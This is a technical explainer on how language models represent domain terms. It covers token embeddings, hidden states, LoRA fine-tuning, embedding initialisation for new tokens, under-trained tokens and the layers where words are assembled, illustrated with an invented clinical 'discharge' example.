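# Interpreting token embeddings and hidden states in a fine-tuned language model

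## Token embeddings, hidden states and low-rank adapters

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The model represents each piece of the text as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and updates each vector many times before making a prediction. Interpretability researchers try to find out what information these vectors carry. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower body of text such as contracts or hospital notes, may change that information. Anyone who has fine-tuned a model on specialised text may want to know whether it now represents a technical word differently. To find out, they need to know something about where the vectors come from and which parts of the model the training changed.

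### From a word to a prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (whole words, parts of words or single characters) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The most common procedure is byte pair encoding. *Vocabulary expansion through optimal initialization* (Linder, 2025) describes it as repeatedly merging frequent neighbours into new tokens until the vocabulary reaches a set size, which was about 32,000 in Linder's experiments. The tokenizer is trained separately from the model, and it compresses text best when the text resembles its training data. A common English word therefore tends to get a single token, while a drug name or an identifier from a private programming language may break into several.

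The model then looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The embedding does not depend on the surrounding text, so "discharge" has the same embedding in an electronics manual and in a hospital letter.

After the lookup comes a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the path through the stack as a residual stream. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that at any depth the vector equals the token embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. In most current models a layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network known as an MLP, and the update at one token position runs

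m = h₍ℓ₋₁₎ + Attention(norm(h₍ℓ₋₁₎))

h₍ℓ₎ = m + MLP(norm(m))

where norm rescales a vector to a standard size, h₍₀₎ is the token embedding and h₍ℓ₎ is the hidden state after layer ℓ. Many papers call the same object an activation.

Attention moves information between positions through several heads that run in parallel. In each head, one matrix turns the hidden state at the current position into a query, and another turns the hidden states at the available positions into keys. Each available position gets a weight based on how well its key matches the query, and the weights sum to one. A third matrix produces a value vector at each position, the head takes the weighted sum of these vectors, and an output matrix maps the sum back to width d. In a decoder, the type of transformer behind most text-generating models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The hidden state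 at "discharge" can therefore carry information about an earlier "patient" but not about any word that comes later.

The MLP works on each position separately. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) describes its layout in Llama models. A gate matrix and an up matrix each project the incoming vector. The network applies a smooth non-linear function to the gate matrix's output, multiplies the result element by element with the up matrix's output, and uses a down matrix to return the product to width d. Each layer therefore has seven weight matrices, these three and the query, key, value and output matrices of attention.

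After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which also has one row per vocabulary entry. Each row gives one score, and the softmax function turns the scores s into probabilities pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). With a vocabulary of two tokens and scores of 2 and 1, the probabilities would be about 73% and 27%.

According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer and holds a prediction of the next token at the last. This is also why the unembedding matrix does not simply undo the embedding. Elhage and colleagues describe a model with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows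 "Barack". The model uses a token's embedding row when the token appears in the input, and its unembedding row to score the token as a possible next one.

### Directions in hidden-state space

A single coordinate of a hidden state, such as the 1,207th, may have no meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The rotation would change the individual coordinates but preserve the angles between vectors. Much interpretability work therefore studies directions, which requires three elementary operations.

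For a hidden state with only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and a second vector, v = (2, 0), the dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so h·v = 3×2 + 4×0 = 6. The length of h is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the length of v is 2. The projection of h onto v measures how far h extends along v, and equals the dot product divided by the length of v, 6/2 = 3. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, 6/(5×2) = 0.6. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones. If h doubles to (6, 8), the projection doubles to 6 but the cosine similarity stays at 0.6. A fine-tune that only lengthened every hidden state would therefore change projections but not cosine similarities. Cosine similarity also has distortions, partly because, as *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes, the standard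 training objective does not single out this way of measuring angles.

A concept direction is a vector v in hidden-state space for which the projection of a hidden state h, h·v/‖v‖, is high on text that involves the concept and low on other text. Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that such vectors exist. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, lists some of the evidence for it, including models that represent place and historical time linearly, and a simple linear classifier that separates true from false statements across many topics.

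*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) compares three ways to find a concept direction. The first is to subtract the representations of two texts that differ only in the concept, such as grammatical gender. The second is to look for a vector that changes the concept's value when added to the hidden states. The third is to train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept and use its weights as the direction. The definition above doesn't guarantee that these methods yield the same vector, and a vector that predicts a concept well may have no effect when added to the hidden states.

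The formal definitions differ too. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) requires that moving along the direction make an attribute more likely without changing causally unrelated attributes, and it treats any positive multiple of the vector as the same direction. This convention is sensible for statements about meaning, but adding the vector to a running model still requires choosing a length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

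There is also a theoretical reason to expect directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* proves that, in a simplified model where yes-or-no concepts underlie both the context and the next token, learning to predict the next token produces linear representations of those concepts. The proof does not show that a given model has a direction for a particular sense of a word, so this still has to be checked.

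### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning starts from the trained weights and adjusts all of them to make the new text more probable. For a model with 8 billion weights, this produces 8 billion new values.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper route, low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns an addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ maps k numbers to d numbers, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 64. A reduces the input vector to r numbers, B expands them into an update of d numbers, and the constant α scales that update. Training begins with random values in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the model starts out identical to the base model.

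A low-rank adapter can have far fewer weights than the matrix it adapts. According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), an adapter's weight count is its rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, while its rank-16 adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or one for every 128 in the original. The share can be smaller over a whole model. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that a rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices of Google's gemma-2-9b has 17,891,328 trainable weights, or 0.193% of the total.

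Whether such a small change is enough depends on the training material. When Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3's query and value matrices to a task of writing database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, a difference well within the noise. They did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and thought a task in a different language from the original training data would probably be an exception. In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind once the dataset exceeded what the adapter could store. Even when the two methods perform equally well, they can change the weights differently. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which full fine-tuning learned changes of 10 to 100 times the rank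 of a typical adapter.

LoRA helps interpretation because the whole change to a matrix is one known product, (α/r)BA. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned matrix gives back the original, up to rounding. The PEFT library, a widely used adapter toolkit covered in Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation, can also switch an adapter off for a single run. Researchers can then run the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model with everything else held constant.

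The factor α/r is easy to forget when comparing adapters, but two adapters with identical B and A can change a model by different amounts if their factors differ. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* uses α = 2r, a factor of 2. The default in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* is rank 64 with α = 32, a factor of 0.5, and PEFT's defaults give 1. Some adapters divide α by √r instead of r.

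### Which matrices an adapter covers

Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. With the number of trainable weights on GPT-3 fixed at about 18 million, they found that dividing the weights between the query and value matrices worked much better than putting them all in the query matrices or all in the key matrices. Raschka, in *where to insert lora adapters*, traces the common default of adapting queries and values to this experiment, and adds that it did not test the MLP.

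Later tests favour adapting more than the attention matrices. Thinking Machines compared two adapters of nearly equal size on Llama-3.1-8B. The adapter on the MLP matrices (rank 128, 0.24 billion weights) learned better than the one on the attention matrices (rank 256, 0.25 billion weights). Adapting the attention matrices as well brought no further gain.

In practice, most adapters seem to leave the token embeddings and the unembedding matrix untrained. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) breaks down a pool of 958 publicly shared adapters by the matrices they cover. Of these, 766 covered exactly the seven attention and MLP matrices, and 91 covered only query and value. Another 39 added the unembedding matrix to the seven, and 2 added both the unembedding matrix and the token embeddings. According to Hugging Face's documentation, PEFT's "all-linear" option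 leaves out the output layer, and token embeddings are trained only when the user asks for it. An adapter's configuration file lists its targets and is worth reading before any analysis, since token embeddings that weren't trained are the same as the base model's.

### A running example: "discharge"

The word "discharge" can mean a patient's release from hospital or the release of electrical charge. Clinicians also use it for fluid from a wound, but this example ignores that sense. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a general model on its clinical notes. The model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and its MLPs are four times as wide as its hidden states. The hospital puts rank-16 adapters with α = 32 on all seven matrices of every layer, which adds about 48 million trainable weights to the 8.6 billion frozen ones in those matrices. "Discharge" is a single token, and its embedding stays frozen.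 The model and its numbers, here and in later sections, are invented for illustration.

Suppose also that someone has found a concept direction for release from hospital, and projects the hidden state at "discharge" after layer 20 onto that direction.

| Text up to the word | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "The patient is ready for discharge" | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| "The technician measured the capacitor's discharge" | 0.5 | 2.0 |

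In the base model, the two sentences lie 2.5 apart, which suggests that the hidden state distinguishes the senses of "discharge" even before fine-tuning on hospital notes. But two sentences are weak evidence. Attention may have carried the general topic over from "patient", and the direction may track medical text of any kind. Sentences that mention a patient but describe an electrical discharge would help to separate word sense from topic.

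Fine-tuning raised the hospital sentence's projection from 3.0 to 4.5 and the electrical sentence's by the same 1.5, so the two are still 2.5 apart. On these figures, training shifted both hidden states along the direction without changing the distinction between the senses. The increase in the top row alone therefore doesn't show that training strengthened the hospital sense.

Neither comparison shows whether the model uses what the projection measures, because a hidden state can hold information that no later layer uses. Testing this requires removing the hidden state's component along the direction while the model runs and checking whether "home" becomes a less likely continuation of "The patient is ready for discharge". The adapters in layers 21 to 32 could also make the fine-tuned model write quite different continuations even if the hidden state after layer 20 had not changed.

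## What a single token's embedding encodes and when fine-tuning changes it

The token embedding is the simplest vector to inspect, because reading it doesn't require running the model on any text. Comparing embeddings between the base and fine-tuned models is also a quick first check on a fine-tune. If a domain term's embedding is the same in both, any change in how the model handles the term comes from other weights.

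### Reading a row by its nearest neighbours

The usual way to interpret a token's row of 4,096 numbers is to compute its cosine similarity with every other row and list the tokens that score highest. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, compared the rows of dozens of open models this way. In many of them, two unrelated tokens have a similarity close to zero, and many of the pairs well above zero are variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Words related only in meaning, such as "cat" and "dog", have lower similarity. Guha suggests that both rows point partly in a shared "animal" direction without being very similar to each other, but calls the idea speculative.

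Guha also tested the well-known analogy that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The 40 nearest tokens, excluding those containing "king", "woman" or "women", included "queen" and "girl", though "queen" was not first. Ranking in the top 40 of tens of thousands of tokens is far better than chance, but too imprecise to define a word.

The kind of neighbour a token has also depends on the model. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) compared two multilingual models of similar size and found that a token's neighbours were often direct translations in mT5-XL, but usually related words in the same language in XLM-R-XL. *Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2025) clustered vocabulary tokens and found synonyms such as "rapid" and "quickly" together, as well as inflections such as "shows" and "showed".

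In the running example, the nearest neighbours of "discharge" might be "Discharge", "discharged" and "discharges", followed by "release" and "emission". Such a list shows related forms of the word and roughly its topics, but not which sense the model assigns to it in a given sentence, because "discharge" has one row for all its senses. Even if the list contained only hospital words, the model could still represent the electrical sense, because later layers can derive it from the context. Many tokenizers also have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space or a capital letter, each with its own row, so it helps to check which one occurs in the text.

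Neighbours are even less informative for word fragments. Linder gives the example of the "'t" in "can't", which occurs in so many words that its embedding acts mainly as an identifier.

### When a training step changes a row

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss changes when the weight changes. At one position the loss is L = −log p_c, where c is the token that actually comes next. The score of token i is sᵢ = uᵢ·h, where uᵢ is the token's unembedding row and h is the final hidden state after normalisation. Differentiating the loss through the softmax gives

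∂L/∂sᵢ = pᵢ − 1[i = c]

∂L/∂uᵢ = (pᵢ − 1[i = c]) h

where 1[i = c] equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A training step moves the correct token's row towards h, and moves every other row away from h in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. In the earlier example with two tokens at 73% and 27%, suppose the second is correct. The first row then has gradient 0.73h and the second −0.73h. As *AF-Muon* (2026) notes, softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so each position contributes to the gradient of every unembedding row, although most of these contributions are minute in a large vocabulary.

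Input rows work differently. The model copies the row eᵢ into each position where token i occurs, so its gradient is a sum over those positions only:

∂L/∂eᵢ = Σ gₜ, over all positions t that hold token i

Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that enters the first layer at position t. If the token does not occur in the batch, the sum is empty and the gradient is zero. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) concludes that the input embedding rows of rare words therefore receive only a few updates.

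A row can still move without a gradient. Many optimisers use momentum, which keeps a row moving for some steps after its token last appeared. Weight decay, which multiplies weights by a number slightly below one at each step, can also shrink the rows of absent tokens. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that some models are trained with weight decay on all weights, some with decay only on the rows in the current batch, and some with no decay on embeddings. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.1, a thousand steps would shorten an unused row by about 0.2% and leave its direction unchanged. So a slightly shorter row with the same direction isn't evidence that the model learned anything about the token.

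Some models use a single matrix for both purposes, which is called weight tying. The gradients from the two uses then add up, so the row for "discharge" can change in full fine-tuning even if no training text contains the word. GPT-2, Gemma and the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion weights use weight tying, while Llama 3 and the larger Qwen3 models do not, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026).

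Tying also affects a token's neighbours, which partly reflect where the model predicts the token, as well as what the token means as input. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open research model. After they fitted a linear map between the matrices, the tied rows had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's unembedding rows and 0.53 with its input rows. The two versions had somewhat different training data, but a second pair of models trained on the same data showed the same pattern, with similarities of 0.64 and 0.51. They suggest that output gradients dominate early in training, and scaling up the input gradients did reduce the bias toward the unembedding matrix.

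The average similarity between token embeddings also differs between models. Guha found averages typically between 0.1 and 0.9 in a group of models, most of them with tied input and output embeddings, so a similarity of 0.4 could be unusual in one model and ordinary in another.

It is less clear how far full fine-tuning moves the embedding rows in practice. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the update to the embedding layer as minor, but mentions this as background rather than as a finding. The most likely exception is a domain term that occurs in most batches, since its input row receives a gradient far more often than most rows do.

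### When LoRA leaves the row unchanged

The hospital model, like most LoRA fine-tunes, keeps the base model's token embeddings, so "discharge" has the same neighbours in both models and enters the first layer as the same vector. Any change in how the model represents the term is therefore in the hidden states. If the two models' embeddings appear to differ, a likely cause is a mistake, such as loading the wrong base model or storing the two models at different precision.

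One exception is when the user trains the full embedding layer alongside the adapters. The gradient argument above then applies as it does in full fine-tuning. In a tied model, training the unembedding matrix can have the same effect.

A LoRA adapter on the embedding matrix, with matrices A and B, can also change a token's embedding. It adds (α/r)Baᵢ to the row of token i, where aᵢ is that token's column of A. All rows share B, so a rank-16 adapter can only move them within the same 16 dimensions. If A starts with random values and B with zeros, a token that never occurs in the fine-tuning text keeps its random column while B changes, so its row moves in an arbitrary way. A changed row therefore doesn't show that the token occurred in that text. If A starts at zero instead, the row of a token that never occurs doesn't change.

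An earlier stage of training may also have changed the embeddings. Linder trained the entire embedding and unembedding matrices for four epochs before adding LoRA adapters to the transformer layers, so checking only which layers the adapters target would miss the earlier change. Subtracting the base model's embedding matrix from the fine-tuned model's shows any such change.

### New tokens for domain terms

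People fine-tuning a model sometimes add a token, with its own row in the embedding matrix, for a term the tokenizer would otherwise split into several tokens. The base model has no row to compare it with, so what the new row encodes depends heavily on how it was initialised and trained.

A new token's embedding is often initialized as the average of the embeddings of the pieces it replaces. *Token Distillation* (Dobler, Elliott and de Melo, 2025) argues that this average misses most of the meaning. Its example is "palatable", which a tokenizer may split into "pal", "at" and "able", none of which has much to do with taste. The model assembles the word's meaning in its layers, so averaging the embeddings cannot recover it.

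Their method is a form of self-distillation, in which the original model serves as the teacher for its own extended version. The model first reads a text with the original pieces, and then reads the same text with the single new token. Training adjusts only the new embedding e, to minimise the average of

‖hₑ(i) − h(j)‖²

where h(j) is the hidden state of a later token in the original version and hₑ(i) is the hidden state of that same token in the new version. The new row thus learns to affect the rest of the text as the pieces did. Dobler and colleagues used at most 25 snippets of 50 tokens per term, and could initialise 2,500 new tokens on one GPU in under ten minutes.

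They tested the method on eight models, adding frequent biomedical words as new tokens. The models answered medical benchmark questions and wrote definitions of the new tokens, and a larger language model judged whether the definitions were correct. The averages were as follows.

| Method for the new embeddings | Benchmark score | Correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Original tokenization, no new tokens | 66.5 | 95.8% |
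| Random values | 57.5 | 0.1% |
| Average of the pieces | 60.8 | 18.6% |
| Next-token prediction, training all embeddings | 59.8 | 33.3% |
| Next-token prediction, training only the new ones | 63.0 | 59.4% |
| Token Distillation | 64.6 | 74.4% |
| Token Distillation with scaled next-token prediction | 64.7 | 83.3% |

The definitions are a better test of the new embeddings than the benchmark. With random embeddings, the model still scored 57.5 on the benchmark, presumably because it can answer or guess many of the questions without understanding the new token, but it produced almost no correct definitions. Training all embeddings on the small set of snippets did worse than training only the new ones, and Dobler and colleagues found that it had degraded the original embeddings.

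The 74.4% average for Token Distillation includes a score of zero for Llama-3.2-3B, which ties its input and output embedding matrices. The objective doesn't limit the norm of the new embedding, and in a tied model the same embedding is also used to score the token as an output. One new embedding's norm grew so large that the model generated its token constantly. Adding a scaled next-token objective limited the norm and raised that model's score to 79.5%.

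Linder matches output probabilities instead of hidden states. If P is the model's next-token distribution after reading the original pieces and Q is its distribution after reading the new token, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

over the original vocabulary. Linder added 800 tokens to a coding model with 7 billion weights. When the new embeddings started from averages and learned by next-token prediction instead, the divergence rose over the course of training. The new tokens were drifting away from the effect of the pieces they replaced, so a new token for a term need not mean to the model what the old spelling did.

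The new unembedding row needs separate treatment because the original model never predicts the new token and so cannot serve as a teacher. Linder copies the row of the token's first piece. For example, "numpy" starts with the row for "num", because the model already predicts "num" where "numpy" would begin. Before further training, the nearest neighbour of "numpy" in the unembedding matrix is "num", with a similarity of 1. An embedding averaged from a token's pieces likewise starts close to them. An added token's neighbours may therefore reflect its starting values rather than training, and comparing them with those values helps distinguish the two.

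### Concept Tokens

A new token can also stand for a concept that has no fixed spelling in the text. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) collected definitions of a concept, replaced its name with a new token throughout, and trained only that token's embedding by next-token prediction, keeping the rest of the model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, frozen. They hypothesize that an embedding trained to help predict many different definitions will capture the concept itself.

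GPT-5 wrote 20 paragraphs defining hallucination, a fluent but false statement, and used the word 102 times in them. Sastre and Rosá then had the model answer 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question set based on Wikipedia, without access to any documents. They varied only the instruction in the system prompt.

| Instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the concept token | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% |
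| No instruction | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% |
| Do not generate the concept token | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% |
| Do not generate hallucinations | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% |
| The same, with all the definitions in the prompt | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% |

The hallucination rate changed in the expected direction, but the negated token mostly made the model decline to answer. When the model did answer, it was correct 45% of the time, compared with 47% without any instruction. The ordinary word "hallucinations" reduced false answers slightly more than the trained token did, so this experiment gives little reason to think the new embedding encodes more than the word does. None of the five conditions used a token trained on an unrelated concept, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from having any unfamiliar vector in the prompt.

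The second experiment gives stronger evidence. Recasting is a teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a learner's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. When an English learner's answer contained a mistake, the model recast it 62% of the time if told to use the concept token, and 17% if told to use "recasting" by name. When given the name, it usually corrected the mistake explicitly instead. Putting all the definitions in the prompt raised the figure to 94%, but the model then also "corrected" 90% of answers that had no mistakes, compared with 54% for the concept token. The token evidently encoded something from the definitions that the word "recasting" alone did not convey to the model.

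Sastre and Rosá also trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on an invented article about an "Austral Tower" in Montevideo. With the first token, the model correctly answered questions about the tower's builder and location. With the second, it described a landmark in Uruguay but made up names, dates and heights. The test had only ten prompts per tower, but it suggests that an embedding can retrieve knowledge already in the model's layers much more easily than it can store new facts. Given a new token for an unfamiliar drug, a model might similarly describe the right kind of medicine but make up the dose.

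Sastre and Rosá leave open how the learned embeddings relate to the existing ones, so it is unclear whether a concept token's nearest neighbours would reveal its concept.

### Under-trained tokens

Some embedding rows carry little meaning because training barely updated them. The tokenizer is often trained on different data than the model, so a string can enter the vocabulary but almost never appear in the model's training text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Such tokens, which many researchers call glitch tokens, can cause garbled output.

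The detection method of Land and Bartolo follows from the gradients above. In an untied model, the input row of an unseen token receives no gradient, so it stays at its small initial length or shrinks towards zero under weight decay. An unusually short row therefore suggests an unseen token. Tied models need a different test. Unseen tokens are never the correct prediction, so training pushes their rows in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo therefore average the rows of tokens known to be unused and look for other rows that point the same way.

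They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its tokens, and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. These tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. To see how many they missed by testing only 2%, they ran the test on all 49,575 eligible tokens of an OLMo model. It confirmed 191, and 175 of them were in the most suspicious 2%.

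*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the longest unembedding rows in GPT-2, which ties its embedding and unembedding weights, belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens, so a short row is not a warning sign in every model. *MUTANT* (2025) used the direction test on tied Llama-3.2-1B models and added dummy tokens that never occurred in training as a clean reference. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes a newer detector, GlitchMiner, that makes no assumptions about the embeddings and searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible.

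Under-trained tokens matter for domain terms because they are likely to appear in specialised text. Land and Bartolo found " affidav", a fragment of "affidavit", in two models. In the coding model StarCoder2, variable names and their parts made up 44% of the under-trained tokens that *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined. If such a token is common in the fine-tuning data, LoRA with frozen embeddings leaves its uninformative embedding unchanged, and the adapters can only change how the layers respond to it. For frozen models, *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the affected text into different tokens. Training the embeddings can give the token a meaningful embedding, but a large change then shows that the model learned the token almost from scratch, and is weak evidence of whether it revised an existing sense.

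## Finding the position and layer where a domain term is represented

Because the token embeddings are frozen, only the hidden states can show a change in how the model represents a domain term. The hospital model has 32 layers, so a 500-token clinical note produces 16,000 hidden states, one for each token at each layer. Studying a term requires choosing a position and a layer, and a poor choice gives a vector that contains little information about the term, or mostly information about something else.

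### How a tokenizer splits a technical word

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. In an example from *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, GPT-2's tokenizer splits the word into "p", "neu", "moth" and "orax". None of these pieces has an obvious medical meaning. ClinicalBERT uses five pieces, "p", "ne", "um", "oth" and "orax", according to *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision--Language Processing* (2022), while PubMedBERT, whose vocabulary comes from biomedical text, has a single token for the word.

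How a term is split into tokens also depends on its spelling. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. Fine-tuning with a new tokenizer can also change the split. *Medical knowledge representation enhancement in large language models through clinical tokens optimization* describes adding medical tokens to LLaMA2's vocabulary before fine-tuning. The term's tokens then no longer match between the base and fine-tuned models, but the last token ends at the same point in the text in both, so the last positions still correspond.

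In a decoder, the hidden state at "p" depends only on that piece and the text before it. The piece alone can't identify "pneumothorax", since "p" could begin thousands of words. Feucht and colleagues make the same point about "Space Needle". The text after "Space" could continue with "Jam" or "Station", so the model cannot add information about Seattle until it reaches "Needle". They mention an exception for predictable names, since "The", "E" and "iff" may be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower. Similarly, after a description of a collapsed lung, the hidden state at "p" may already encode "pneumothorax" as a likely continuation, and a probe that succeeds there is detecting a prediction based on the context.

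### Where the pieces come together

Researchers call the assembly of a word from its pieces detokenization. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for it in the hidden states at the last piece of each word in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. They first trained a probe to distinguish 10,000 real words, each two to four pieces long, from nonwords. They made the nonwords by shuffling pieces between words while keeping typical word endings at the end.

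They then took words that have their own token, split them artificially into two to five pieces, and checked whether the row of the input embedding matrix closest to the hidden state was the one for the whole word. They repeated this with misspelt words. Words without their own token have no such row, so for these they inserted the hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, and counted how often the model generated the original word.

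| Test at the last piece | Best layer | Success at that layer | Success in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling words from nonwords | 13 | 89% | – |
| Closest embedding, artificially split words | about 15 | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Closest embedding, misspelt words | about 15 | about 40% | 66% |
| Repeating a word that has no token of its own | 5 to 7 | 64% | 77.4% |

To check whether the probe had only recognised common combinations of pieces, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last piece of words with at least three pieces. Accuracy fell to 61%, so the difference between words and nonwords depends largely on the word being complete.

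The repetition test is the most relevant to technical terms, which often have no token of their own. It failed at every layer for 22.6% of the words, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stored representation of these words. A rare drug name could easily be one of them, so it is worth running this test on a domain term before interpreting the hidden state at its last token.

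Feucht and colleagues found another sign that models assemble words from their pieces. They trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of general text to recover a position's token, or a neighbouring one, from the hidden state at that position. At the last piece of a word, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding pieces dropped sharply in the early layers, far more than at other tokens. The pattern held in Llama-2-7B on 80,606 test positions from Wikipedia. It also held for names such as "Star Wars" and in Llama-3-8B.

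They interpret this erasure as a by-product of forming a representation of the whole word. Erasure is a poor way to detect individual terms, though. When they used it to list the sequences that Llama-2-7B treats as units, the list included only about 1.6% of the multi-token words in the Wikipedia sample. A term that shows no erasure may still have a good representation.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) identified particular components that assemble word pieces into whole words. They used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another to see what changes. They also split single-token words into pieces and compared the hidden state at the last piece with that of the intact word, two layers before the end. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err"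 and "or".

In 6,409 pairs like this one, where the two words share the last piece, they copied the attention output of one early layer from the successful run into the failed one. On average, this closed 53% of the gap to the successful word. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1%, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention evidently brings information about earlier pieces to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. Kaplan and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by removing the MLP updates that resembled the whole word, which cut its retrieval from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random updates had little effect.

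Copying the entire hidden state closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words split into two pieces and by layer 6 for words split into six pieces. Busigin and Pinter number the first layer 0, so their layer 2 is h₍₃₎ in this report's notation. Across twelve models, the depth depended on how the model encodes word order. Models with rotary position encoding, which Llama uses, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten.

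These layers are earlier than those in the table because the two methods measure different things. Patching shows when the last position holds enough information for later layers to complete the word, while the closest-embedding test shows when the hidden state itself resembles the whole word's embedding. The layers in the table are probably the safer guide for reading the vector directly.

Busigin and Pinter could not test technical terms that always take several tokens, because they needed the intact word as a reference. A model can fail to assemble a word when the last piece carries little information. After "advance" and "d", Llama-2-7B predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had begun a new word. It did not make this mistake when the word was split into "ad" and "vanced".

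The hidden states at a word's middle pieces often represent part of the word. In an example from Mehta, Subramani and colleagues' *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The hidden state at "ay" could be decoded as "Lay" in the first layer, and the one at "la" as "Layla" in the fifth. They saw this step-by-step merging in several languages. Averaging the hidden states over all of a term's pieces would mix the whole word with these fragments, so it is usually better to use the hidden state at the last piece.

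### When the clue comes after the term

"Discharge" is a single token, so assembly isn't a problem, but its sense depends on context. Consider two sentences:

- "The discharge took hours because the pharmacy was busy."
- "The discharge took hours because the capacitor was large."

The text up to "discharge" is the same in both sentences, so the hidden states at that word are also the same at every layer, apart from rounding. This is true of both the base model and the fine-tuned model, so neither can distinguish the senses at that position, however well it handles the whole sentence. The clue first affects the hidden states at "pharmacy" or "capacitor", where attention can draw on the earlier "discharge". Encoders such as PubMedBERT process text in both directions and don't have this limitation, so advice based on them may not apply here.

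The simplest solution is to use sentences in which the clue comes before the term. Reading the hidden state at a later position, such as the full stop, is also possible, but the state there reflects the whole sentence, so it would differ between the two examples even if "process" replaced "discharge". That replacement is a useful control.

### What early, middle and late layers hold

Early layers mostly hold the current token and information from its immediate neighbours. Lenses, which translate hidden states into vocabulary words, give noisy results in roughly the first third of the model, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. These layers can still hold useful information, since Busigin and Pinter's probe could predict from the first few layers whether the model would assemble a word successfully.

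More abstract content tends to appear in the middle layers. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect, the lens readouts included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the final few layers, the readouts switched to the predicted next token.

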